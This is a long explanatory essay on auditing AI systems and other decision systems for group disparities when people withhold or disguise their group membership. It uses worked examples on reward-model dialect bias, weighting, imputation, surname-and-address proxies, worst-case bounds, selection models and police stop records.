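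Some software failures have independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues suggest bug reports on public code repositories as a possible application, and faulty live captions at a public event might be another. But if a chatbot misunderstands a dialect in thousands of private conversations, each user sees only their own conversations, so an auditor can't use one user's complaint to learn how often others stayed silent.

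### Feedback that becomes training data

Feedback can also change the system itself. Developers often train a reward model to score a chatbot's replies as people would, then use the scores to adjust the chatbot. If the preference data contains little of a group's language, the reward model may score replies in that language inaccurately.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, their term for African American English. They used rule-based programs to rewrite 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, in the dialect. The models' accuracy in picking the better reply fell by an average of 4 percentage points, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the 17. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked in standard English for their partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the reply that gave a PIN when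 the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also tended to give the rewritten replies lower scores, and they scored replies in standard English higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. Results for text written by people were mixed, with slightly more models giving higher scores to the African American Language versions than to the standard ones. Most of that text came from Twitter and had no prompt, which made it a less natural test of a reward model. The evidence of bias is therefore strongest for software-rewritten text, and that test assumes the rewriting did not change which reply was better.

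Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference data, which they think may partly explain the drop in accuracy. Those preferences typically come from paid annotators, so the finding does not show that silence among ordinary users caused the bias. A developer who trained on users' ratings instead could still have the same shortage if speakers of the dialect wrote to the chatbot in standard English or seldom rated its replies.

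Finch and colleagues found that those speakers often prefer standard English from a text chatbot, so more ratings from them would not necessarily make a chatbot reply in their dialect. The harm is clearer when a reward model favors a worse or less safe reply, whatever dialect the user wants in return. Auditors who use such a model to grade conversations that users left unrated will also get less accurate grades for some dialects than for others.

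## Filling in missing group labels by weighting, imputation and proxies

An auditor with unlabelled records can drop them, count some labelled records more heavily to make up for them, or guess the missing labels. Which of these gives the right answer depends on why people left the label blank, and the auditor can rarely tell why from the log alone.

### When an auditor can drop the blanks

Dropping unlabelled records can be safe even if people withhold their group because of what it is. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*, explain that the remaining records give valid results if, among otherwise similar people in the same group, leaving a blank is unrelated to the outcome. Their example is a US health survey that asked about alcohol. How much people drink probably affects whether they answer, but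 people who skip the question probably have much the same blood pressure as people who drink the same amount and answer it. A researcher studying how blood pressure varies with drinking can therefore leave out those who skipped the question.

The same reasoning applies to the invented voice assistant, which gets 5% of group A's requests wrong and 20% of group B's. Suppose 6,000 of B's 10,000 members leave the group question blank because they distrust the company, but the assistant fails them as often as it fails the rest of B. The 4,000 labelled members then have 800 errors, so B's recorded error rate is still 20% and the recorded gap of 15 percentage points is correct.

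*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) models disclosure as a probability *t*(*x*, *y*, *a*) that a person reports their group, where *x* is the features the system uses, *y* is the true answer it is meant to predict and *a* is the protected attribute. As the log grows, the rate calculated from a group's disclosed records approaches the correct rate for that group if reporting is unrelated to the system's result among the people being compared. For error rates among people with the same true answer, this condition holds if *t* depends only on *y* and *a* and the system does not use *a*.

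Suppose a lender wants to know how often its model rejects Black applicants who would repay. If these applicants disclose their race less often than others, but at the same rate whatever their credit history, the disclosed records are enough to estimate this. If those with short credit histories disclose least, and the model also rejects them most, the audit will miss many of these rejections and underestimate the rate. In either case, low disclosure makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 Black applicants would repay and a fifth of them disclose, the auditor has only 200 records.

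### Weighting the people who disclose

Inverse-probability weighting is a correction for cases where some kinds of people disclose more readily than others. If a person had a one in five chance of disclosing, their record counts as five. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes the result as a "pseudo-population" in which no data are missing. The estimated error rate for group B is

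Σ(*Y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*p*ᵢ),

where the sums run over B's labelled records, *Y*ᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 for a success, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a person like *i* discloses.

Suppose a different system serves a group B whose older members get worse results and disclose less often.

| B's members | People | Error rate | Share who disclose | Labelled records | Labelled errors | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted errors |
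|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5,000 | 10% | 80% | 4,000 | 400 | 1.25 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Older | 5,000 | 30% | 20% | 1,000 | 300 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 5,000 | 700 | | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The labelled records alone give an error rate of 700 in 5,000, or 14%. Weighting restores the true rate of 20%.

But the auditor can't calculate B's disclosure rates of 80% and 20% from the log, because it shows how many younger users left the question blank but not how many of them belonged to B. An auditor who uses the overall disclosure rate for each age assumes that both groups disclose at the same rate at that age. Suppose group A also has 5,000 members of each age, and all of them disclose. The log then shows that 90% of younger users and 60% of older users disclosed, and weights based on those figures raise the estimated error rate for B only from 14% to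 15.5%. A separate survey showing that half of B's members are older would let the auditor correct the weights. The auditor would still have to assume that older members of B who disclose have the same error rate as those who don't.

That last assumption fails in the version of the voice assistant example where the worst-served people don't state their group. The assistant gets 8% of requests wrong for the 4,000 members of B who state their group and 28% for the 6,000 who leave it blank. Suppose the auditor learns from outside the log that B has 10,000 members and counts each labelled record as 2.5. The 320 labelled errors become 800 in 10,000 requests, which is still 8%. Splitting the records by age or device wouldn't help, because none of the badly served people stated their group, so no labelled record can represent them.

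*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) examines hiring audits that rely on applicants volunteering their demographic data. It says it is "nearly impossible" for the missing data to be completely random, describes the process behind the gaps as "fundamentally untestable", and recommends studying why people choose to share. Such a study could supply the disclosure rates that weighting needs, if applicants who withhold their data from the employer were willing to talk to researchers.

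### Imputing the missing labels

Imputation fills in missing group labels instead of discarding the records that lack them. The auditor uses the labelled records to build a model that predicts a person's group from everything else in the log, then draws each missing label at random according to the predicted probabilities. In multiple imputation, the auditor repeats the draw to make several completed copies of the data, computes the gap between groups in each copy and averages the results. Differences between the copies add to the margin of error, which therefore reflects some of the uncertainty about who belongs to which group.

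According to Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, imputation usually gives more precise estimates than weighting because it uses the incomplete records. But it needs a more complicated model, and a poor model can cause considerable bias when many values are missing. Some researchers combine the two methods. In a British study of people born in 1958, 41% of the participants missed the visit at age 45. Researchers used weights to make up for their absence and imputation to fill in occasional gaps for those who attended. An auditor could similarly use weights for users who have left a system and imputation for those who stayed but skipped a question.

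Both methods, as Seaman and colleagues describe them, assume that the data are missing at random, so imputation fails on the same voice assistant log. The 6,000 unlabelled records contain 1,680 errors and 4,320 successes, all from members of B. Among the labelled records, B accounts for 39% of the errors and 28% of the successes. A model trained on these would assign only 656 of the unlabelled errors and 1,206 of the unlabelled successes to B, and the rest to A. It would estimate error rates of 16.6% for B and 10.8% for A, a gap of 5.9 points instead of 15. Weights based on whether each request succeeded would give the same figures.

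This estimate is better than the 3-point gap the auditor gets by dropping people who left the label blank, because the model at least accounts for their high error rate. If the auditor had left outcomes out of the model, the estimated gap would have been 2.1 points. More imputed copies of the data would not help, since they would all rest on the same assumption that unlabelled people resemble labelled people with the same outcome.

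Imputation can also make a correct estimate wrong. In the earlier case, where 60% of B withheld their group out of distrust but had the same 20% error rate as the rest of B, dropping the blanks gave the correct gap of 15 points. Imputing the labels from outcomes would give 19 points, because the model would assign too many of the unlabelled successes to A. Bartlett and colleagues note that an auditor usually can't tell from the data which assumption is right, so the auditor has to rely on knowledge of the setting.

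Running an audit both with and without the records that lack a group label is a useful but limited check. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports an audit of software used to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. The main analysis kept "Unknown" as a separate category, and a second analysis excluded those records. The results for sex, age and socioeconomic status barely changed, while those for race became less precise because fewer records remained. Neither analysis identified the racial groups of the "Unknown" patients, so the similar results are not evidence that the system treated these patients like others in their group.

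### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Weighting and imputation both need some labelled records, so neither works on a log where nobody has a label. US lenders can't collect an applicant's race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health plans lack it for most members, partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal it, according to research cited in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). Auditors in both fields often use proxies instead.

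The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places. For each race, it multiplies the share of people with the surname who are of that race by the share of that race's population who live in the area. It then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its white residents. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 0.6 to 1.2, so a person with that surname in that neighbourhood has a one in three chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race.

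The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG estimates in an investigation of car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

### Thresholds and averages

An auditor can estimate the gap from the probabilities in two ways. One is to assign each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and drop the rest. The other is to split each person between the groups, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

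*Fairness Under Unawareness* illustrates the problem with thresholds through an example in which a lender serves a richer and a poorer neighbourhood, each with 100 applicants. Group A has 70 applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 30 in the poorer one. With a threshold of 50%, the auditor assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poorer one to group B. The first two lending policies in the table come from the paper, and the third reverses the second.

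| Approval rates | True gap in A's favour | Gap with a threshold | Gap with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0%, for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Richer area: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The threshold exaggerates the gap in all three cases because the address affects both the guess and the loan. Members of B in the richer area are more likely to get a loan, and the auditor counts them as A. Averaging gives the correct gap when the lender treats neighbours the same regardless of group. If the lender treats B worse than A within each neighbourhood, as in the last row, averaging understates the gap. Averaging is therefore least reliable at detecting the kind of discrimination an auditor might most want to find.

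*Fairness Under Unawareness* found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. When location was the only proxy, thresholding overstated the racial gaps in approval and averaging understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%.

Assigning everyone to their most likely group can also make a minority look smaller than it is. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, studied a commercial file of American voters labeled this way. In North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register, the file's share of African American voters was 28.2% below the self-reported share. More than half of the shortfall came from inaccurate probabilities, and the rest came from converting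 them into labels. Applying thresholds to the probabilities made the undercount worse. Dong and colleagues advise auditors to keep the probabilities where they can.

The North Carolina comparison covered 6.4 million voters. It had to leave out another 2.3 million whose race was not on record, because there was nothing to check the guesses against. The error rates therefore describe people who stated their race, but an auditor needs a proxy mainly for people who didn't.

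### Audits of advertising with guessed race

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) found in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that errors in a proxy can also hide bias from audits of social media advertising. In these audits, a researcher pays to show two ads to the same audience at the same time. For example, one ad could be for a job that the platform might associate with white people, while the other should be neutral. The researcher then compares the share of Black people among those who saw each ad. The difference, or skew, comes from the platform's choices, because anything else that affects delivery should affect both ads.

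The researcher needs an audience with a known racial make-up, but few US states publish voters' race. Imana and colleagues therefore tested guessing voters' race with BISG. In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, with a threshold of 50%, about 47% of those labelled Black were white, and 14% of those labelled white were Black.

If the platform responds to people's true race, mixing the groups in this way shrinks the measured skew and can hide bias. Suppose the platform shows the job ad to Black users 20% less often than it would without bias, and to everyone else 20% more often. With accurate labels, Black people would make up 40% of those who saw the job ad and 50% of those who saw the neutral one, a skew of 10 points. With the North Carolina error rates, the researcher would measure only about 3 points. If the platform had no skew, the researcher would still measure zero, so the errors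 should not make an unbiased platform look biased.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction in which the researcher measures the error rates on a dataset where people's race is known, uses them to estimate how many viewers of each ad have the wrong label, and adjusts the totals. In simulated campaigns with an audience of 10,000, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test missed, including cases where the platform showed the ad to Black users between 8% and 26% less often than it should have. The simulations treated the error rates as known exactly, so results from a real campaign would be less certain.

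A proxy hid bias in the ad audits and exaggerated it in the mortgage data because the two systems differed in how they treated mislabelled people. Under the ad model's assumptions, a Black user mislabelled as white is still treated like other Black users. In the mortgage data, a Black applicant in a mostly white area was more likely to get a loan than one in a mostly Black area. An auditor therefore needs to know both how many people the proxy mislabels and how the system treats them.

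### Why hiding undermines a proxy

Concealment damages proxies more than it damages self-reported labels, because people often hide by changing the details a proxy uses. An immigrant who adopts an American surname changes the main input to BISG. Imana and colleagues note that LinkedIn infers gender from first names, so the women who renamed themselves as men in late 2025 may have changed their inferred gender. Someone who avoids dialect can mislead a proxy based on speech or writing. All of them could still have given their true group on a confidential form.

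The usual correction for proxy errors can then make the estimate worse. Suppose 60% of B adapt their speech to the voice assistant, as in the earlier versions of the example, and their experienced gap with A is 7.8 points. An auditor has a proxy that guessed the right group for 90% of people in a test where nobody adapted their speech. But in the log, the 6,000 people who adapt look just like members of A, so the proxy labels only 10% of them as B.

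The guessed labels give error rates of 15.7% for B and 6.5% for A, a gap of 9.2 points. If the auditor corrects for the 10% error rate from the test, the estimate rises to 13.9 points, which is further from the truth and the same as the gap in the earlier version, where the 6,000 claimed to be members of A. The correction removes the random mistakes but can't return the people who hid their membership to B. Imana and colleagues assume that a platform's skew is unrelated to errors in guessing race, and leave the case where they are related to future work. The two are related when people get better treatment because they have hidden their race.

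### Combining a log with census data

Even an accurate proxy usually can't determine the size of a gap. Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two datasets whose individuals can't be matched. The log contains outcomes and proxies, such as surnames and addresses, but group labels appear only in a second source, such as the census, alongside the same proxies. They prove that these sources are generally compatible with many different gaps, however many records each contains, and call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious".

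For example, suppose a neighbourhood has 100 residents, of whom 30 belong to B and 70 to A according to the census, and the system failed 20 of them according to the log. Those 20 could all be in A or all in B. B's error rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 67%, with A's falling from 29% to 0% as B's rises. In general, if *p* is the share of residents in B and *q* is the share the system failed, the share who are both must lie between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*). Adding up these limits over every combination of surname and address gives the range of possible gaps.

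The range shrinks to a single figure if, for every surname and address, the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome. If everyone in the neighbourhood belonged to B, all 20 failures would be B's. The auditor can also get a single figure by assuming that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy values. In the neighbourhood above, this would assign 6 of the 20 failures to B and give both groups an error rate of 20%. Averaging relies on this assumption, which rules out any difference in how the system treats the two groups among neighbours with the same surname. The assumption holds if the proxy includes every input the system uses, because people with identical inputs then get identical results. For a speech recogniser, those inputs would include the recording.

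Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, with county, income or both as the proxy. The ranges were wide, and all of them included both zero and the true gap in approval rates, which was known because applicants had stated their race. In a second case study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, are more optimistic about such ranges. They simulated 25,000 audits, each with three yes-or-no variables. The range of possible gaps always included the true one, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. The mean of all the possible gaps was almost exactly right on average across the simulations. It is less reliable for someone running one audit, because the individual errors had a standard deviation of about 15 points.

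An auditor who knows only the range a disparity falls in can still report a likely problem. In a test on US income data, Ramineni and colleagues found that every possible value of the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

These ranges allow for uncertainty about who is in which group, but they still assume that a surname or address relates to group membership in the same way in both datasets. Concealment can violate that assumption. Suppose the census shows that everyone with a certain surname belongs to A, but some members of B use that surname only when they deal with the system. The method would treat everyone using the surname as certain to belong to A, so the range for that surname would shrink to a single, incorrect figure.

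## Bounds and selection models when silence depends on harm

Weighting and imputation gave the wrong gap for the invented voice assistant because both assume that people who leave the group question blank fare like similar people who answer it. An auditor can instead assume nothing about the silent users and calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the log, known as worst-case bounds. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

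Dutz and colleagues tried these bounds on a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 pandemic, which fewer than half of the people invited completed. About 65% of participants had been employed before the lockdown. The employment rate among everyone invited would therefore be about 30% if none of the nonparticipants had been employed, and about 83% if all of them had. The true rate, according to government records, was 57%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the range equals the share of people who didn't answer, which was about 53% here.

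### Bounds on the voice assistant's gap

A log with blank group labels records everyone's outcome but is missing some people's groups, and the auditor can reason about it in much the same way. In the version of the example where the worst-served members of B hide their group, the log has 10,000 people labelled A, with 500 errors, and 4,000 labelled B, with 320 errors. The other 6,000 people have no label, with 1,680 errors and 4,320 successes.

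The gap, B's error rate minus A's, is highest if every unlabelled error came from B and every unlabelled success from A. B then has 2,000 errors among 5,680 people (35.21%) and A has 500 among 14,320 (3.49%), a gap of 31.7 points. The gap is lowest if every unlabelled error came from A and every unlabelled success from B. A then has 2,180 errors among 11,680 people (18.66%) and B has 320 among 8,320 (3.85%), a gap of −14.8 points. The auditor can't tell from this log alone which group the assistant serves worse.

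If the auditor learns from an outside source that B has 10,000 users, all 6,000 unlabelled people must belong to B, and the gap is exactly 15 points. The answer is exact only because nobody in A left the question blank. If B has fewer users, some of the unlabelled people belong to A, and the auditor can again give only a range.

| What the auditor knows about B's size | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
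|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.8 | 31.7 |
| 8,000 users | −14.2 | 20.8 |
| 9,000 users | −2.5 | 17.7 |
| 9,500 users | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 users | 15 | 15 |

A count of 8,000 hardly raises the lower limit, because the 2,000 unlabelled members of A could still account for all 1,680 errors. The auditor can be sure that the assistant serves B worse only if B has at least 9,143 users.

A population count can still be far more useful than a bigger log, because more records with the same share of blanks would leave the range just as wide. So an auditor with a limited budget might do better to pay for a careful survey of who uses the system, provided people don't hide from the survey too. The same arithmetic works on published hiring audits that report how many applicants had no recorded group.

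Knowing the true size of each group helps less when people pass as members of another group. Suppose the 6,000 had claimed to belong to A, and the auditor knows that each group has 10,000 members and that nobody in A claimed to be in B. The auditor can work out that 6,000 of the 16,000 people labelled A belong to B, but not which ones. Those 6,000 could have had anywhere from none to all of the 2,180 errors recorded under A, so B's error rate minus A's could be anywhere from −18.6 to 25 percentage points.

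### How badly hidden users would have to fare

Worst-case bounds include implausible possibilities, such as every silent user having experienced a failure. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor instead varies a number that describes how hidden users differ from the rest, calculates the gap for each value, and reports the value at which the conclusion changes. Readers can then judge whether that value is plausible.

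Suppose the 6,000 hidden members of B also opted out of having their requests stored, so that the log lacks their outcomes as well as their labels. The auditor knows that B has 10,000 users and that the 4,000 who disclosed had an error rate of 8%. Let *δ* be the hidden members' error rate divided by that 8%. B's overall rate is then 3.2% + 4.8% × *δ*, and since A's rate is 5%, the gap in percentage points is

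4.8*δ* − 1.8.

If hidden and open members fare equally well, *δ* is 1 and the gap is 3 points. The gap disappears when *δ* is 0.375, where hidden members have an error rate of 3%. The assistant therefore serves B worse unless hidden members get well under half as many errors as open members. That could be true if hidden members also adapt their speech, but not if they hide because the assistant keeps failing them.

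A claim that the gap is small would be much more fragile. If the developer claims it is below 5 points, that would be false once *δ* passes 1.42, which means an error rate of about 11% among hidden members. In the example, their true error rate is 28%, so *δ* is 3.5 and the gap is 15 points. The calculation cannot show which value of *δ* is right, so the auditor needs other evidence.

### Selection models and what they need

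Researchers use selection models to try to estimate how silent people differ from those who respond, instead of assuming it. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. It has one equation for whether a person responds and another for their outcome, and it allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be related.

Dutz and colleagues write the first equation in terms of a person's reluctance to respond, *U*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person responds if

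*U* ≤ *p*(*Z*),

where *Z* is something that affects people's willingness, such as a reward, and *p*(*Z*) is the share who respond at that level of *Z*. The analyst estimates how the average outcome changes as *U* rises, extends the pattern to people too reluctant to respond at all, and averages over everyone.

To use a selection model credibly, the analyst needs a variable *Z* that changes who responds without changing their outcomes. Otherwise the estimate depends on the mathematical form the analyst assumed. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives randomised rewards for responding as an example of a suitable *Z*, though it applies a different correction in its own study of a gender gap in entrepreneurship.

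For example, an auditor of the voice assistant could randomly divide its users in two and offer one half a small payment for stating their group. Suppose each half contains 5,000 members of B. Without payment, 2,000 of them answer, with 160 logged errors. With payment, 2,500 answer, with 300 logged errors. Since the halves are otherwise alike, the extra 500 people account for the extra 140 errors. People who answer only when paid therefore have an error rate of 28%, compared with 8% for those who answer without payment.

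This reasoning holds only if the payment deterred nobody from answering and did not change which group anyone claimed, for example by tempting members of A to say they belonged to B. The auditor must also extrapolate to the 2,500 members of B who refused even when offered money. If their error rate was also 28%, B's overall rate is 20%, which is the true rate. But people who refuse payment may differ from people who accept it.

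### Random rewards in a Norwegian survey

Statistics Norway ran such an experiment in its pandemic survey. In April 2020 it invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, and gave them different chances, from zero to 10%, of receiving a prepaid card worth about $110 if they took part. Online participation was 45.7% among people offered nothing and 51.6% among those with a 7% or 10% chance. Because the agency could link the sample to government records, Dutz and colleagues knew the earnings and employment of people who never responded.

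The higher participation rate made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, participants who were offered nothing earned 18% more on average than the population, and those offered the better chances of a reward earned 30% more. An estimated 32.3% of the people whom the reward brought in had lost their jobs or been furloughed during the pandemic, compared with 3.4% of those who took part for nothing. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling did not remove the bias, and made it worse for some outcomes.

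The rewards showed that silence was related to outcomes, but the standard correction was still inaccurate. A Heckman selection model estimated employment before the lockdown at 83%, when the true rate was 57%. Assuming instead a linear relationship between reluctance and employment gave 77%.

Dutz and colleagues think the models failed because people stayed out of the survey for two reasons. Some saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. People who joined because of the reward had earned more before the lockdown than people who joined early without one, but people who joined only after a reminder had earned less. A model with a single scale of reluctance applied the first pattern to everyone who stayed out, including those who had missed the email.

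They then built a model with a separate scale for each reason. On the advice of the agency's survey staff, they assumed that 40% of people never saw an invitation. One version put average monthly earnings before the lockdown between $4,171 and $4,376. This was still at least a third above the true figure of $3,096, but closer than the range of $5,813 to $8,463 from a single-scale model. The new model did better on the share of people who had lost at least a fifth of their earnings, estimating 16.5% when the true figure was 16.2%.

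An auditor could meet the same difficulty, since some users leave a question about race blank because they overlook it and others because they distrust it. Randomising both a payment and a reminder would help separate the two groups. However, people who fear discrimination may refuse to answer however much the auditor can pay, and the auditor would then learn nothing about them from an experiment with payments.

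### How stop records can mask discrimination

Research on police records has dealt with a similar problem in more detail than any audit of a deployed model. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines records that omit civilians whom officers saw but did not stop. If officers stop minority civilians for less serious behaviour than white civilians, the two groups in the records are not comparable.

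Suppose officers see 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians in matching circumstances. In each group, 100 are committing an assault and 100 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone committing an assault, but they stop only the minority jaywalkers. They use force in 20% of the assault stops and 4% of the jaywalking stops.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
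| Recorded stops | 200 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 24 | 20 |
| Force per recorded stop | 12% | 20% |
| Force per encounter | 2.4% | 2% |

Four minority civilians experienced force that they would have escaped if they had been white. An analyst with only the stop records would still conclude that officers are rougher with white civilians, because those records omit the 100 white jaywalkers whom officers neither stopped nor hurt.

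To correct the comparison, let *ρ* be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. The effect of race on force, averaged over stopped minority civilians, is

recorded difference + *ρ* × force rate among stopped white civilians.

The corrected difference here is −8 + 0.5 × 20 = 2 percentage points, or the four extra uses of force over 200 stops. The correction works because a white civilian in one of those extra stops would not have been stopped, and so would have experienced no force.

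Knox and colleagues applied this to about 5 million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed earlier. They couldn't estimate *ρ* from the records, so they took a value from other research. A 2007 study of stops and prior arrests implied that 32% of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory. A 2016 study compared how often stops produced evidence of the suspected crime. The rate was 3.8% for white suspects and 2.5% for Black suspects, which implies that *ρ* is at least 0.34.

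With the lower value, the correction changed the results greatly. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times over the period. An analysis that ignored selection would put the share of those incidents that would not have happened to white civilians at about 10%, but the corrected figure was 39%. The method gives bounds for the average effect over all stops. The uncorrected estimate was 23 more incidents per 1,000 stops in which officers laid hands on Black civilians than if those civilians had been white, and the corrected bounds were 87 and 97.

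These figures rest on the assumptions that officers record every stop in which they use force and never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would have ignored a minority civilian. Force must also be at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in discriminatory ones. Within each recorded context, minority and white civilians must encounter the police in comparable circumstances. Knox and colleagues call this last assumption strong and do not defend it as true.

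### Counting the encounters that left no record

Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, we could calculate the effect of race over all encounters if we also knew the total number of encounters with minority civilians and with white civilians in each kind of context. In the invented example, knowing that there were 1,000 encounters with each group gives force rates of 2.4% and 2%. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars, including those that police ignore.

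Estimating a ratio takes even less information. *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2021) compares the risk of force for minority and white civilians by multiplying the ratio in the stop records by a "bias factor". The factor is the odds that a recorded stop involves a minority civilian, divided by the same odds for all encounters. If minorities make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, it is (0.8/0.2)/(0.25/0.75) = 12. In the invented example, the recorded ratio is 12/20 = 0.6 and the bias factor is 2, so the corrected ratio is 1.2, which equals 24 uses of force divided by 20.

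The analyst needs to know the racial shares of encounters but not their number. The analyst also doesn't have to assume that officers never stop someone only because that person is white, or that discriminatory stops are less violent than others. Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the New York data and found that ignoring selection could lead analysts to understate the effect of race on the risk of force by a factor of 10 or more.

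However, they had to use outside population data to estimate who encounters the police. Knox and colleagues distrust such substitutes, partly because police often stop people who live elsewhere. An auditor who substituted a city's population for a count of the assistant's users would run the same risk, because smart speaker owners are not a random sample of residents.

### A dispute over when selection matters

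Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that selection need not prevent an analyst from measuring discrimination. In their main example, an officer arrests someone, and a prosecutor then reads the officer's report and decides whether to press charges. The arrests may be discriminatory, but they come before the prosecutor learns the person's race. An analyst can therefore ask how the prosecutor would have treated the same arrested people if the report had described them as belonging to another race.

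The comparison is valid under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded details, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make if a person were described as Black or as white. The condition is plausible if the prosecutor sees only the report and the analyst has all of it. It could fail if the prosecutor also read witness statements that the analyst lacks, and such statements were more common in white suspects' cases.

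Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that the condition is very unlikely to hold for police violence. Stopped minority civilians include people committing both serious and minor offences, while stopped white civilians have mostly done something serious. The condition holds only if the two groups still have the same potential for violence, which would require separate biases to cancel exactly. In the jaywalking example, officers would have to use force as readily against jaywalkers as against people committing assault. Knox and colleagues prefer bounds because these do not depend on such a coincidence.

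The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gaebler and colleagues want to estimate the effect of race on the second decision alone, while Knox and colleagues mostly want to estimate its effect over the whole encounter, including the stop. Gaebler and colleagues claim only that their condition may hold approximately in some settings, so showing that it rarely holds exactly does not refute them. But their argument is much stronger for prosecutors working from a file than for officers on the street, who may respond to things that are never recorded.

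Hiring software is closer to the prosecutor, because it usually works from a fixed file that an auditor can obtain in full. The auditor can then study how the software treats applicants, even if discrimination affected who applied. But the auditor would not learn how many people didn't apply because they expected to be rejected, or what they lost as a result.

### Varying two assumptions at once

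In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, the newest work on the New York records, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) suggest that even a large corrected gap may not be evidence of discrimination. They first choose a level of discrimination in stops, which determines how many white civilians are missing from the records, and then add those people to the data with no force used against them. For example, if the records show one stopped civilian of each race and officers used force against both, the difference in the rate of force is zero. Adding two white civilians who were never stopped lowers the white rate to a third and raises the difference to two thirds.

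Leavitt and colleagues then relaxed the assumption that every encounter in the same patrol context was equally likely to involve a minority civilian. Officers who are quick to use force might choose to patrol blocks with more minority residents, which could produce a disparity in force even if each officer treated everyone they met alike. They found a substantial disparity at plausible levels of discrimination in stops, but modest differences in whom officers were likely to meet could overturn the conclusion that discrimination in the use of force caused it. Census data suggested that most patrol areas were mixed enough for such differences to be possible.

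A gap in error rates that an audit misses could likewise have a cause other than how the system responds to a group's speech. For example, if members of group B own cheaper phones with worse microphones, correcting for missing labels would reveal their higher error rate but not its cause.

Leavitt and colleagues point out that the usual missing-data problem is reversed here, because the analyst knows the outcomes of the missing encounters but not how many there were. An auditor who counts every departed user as a failure is in the same position. In the earlier version of the example where people left the assistant, the remaining 8,000 members of B had 880 errors, which put their error rate 6 points above A's. If nobody had left A, the gap would pass 10 points once 377 members of B had left. The auditor could report that number and let readers judge whether so many departures were likely.

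### Learning from the officers who arrest most

Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, estimated the missing population from differences between officers. They studied 134,361 arrests in Chicago and Seattle by nearly 5,000 officers, some of whom made far more arrests than others working similar shifts in the same places. The most active officers leave out fewer of the people they could arrest, so the racial mix of their arrests should be closer to that of everyone at risk of arrest.

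The method assumes that officers on the same assignment encounter the same kinds of potential arrestees, and that there is an officer at the top of the range who would arrest anyone that any other officer would. Together, these assumptions limit how far the racial mix of each officer's arrests can differ from that of the most active officers. Goncalves and colleagues tested those limits and found no significant violations.

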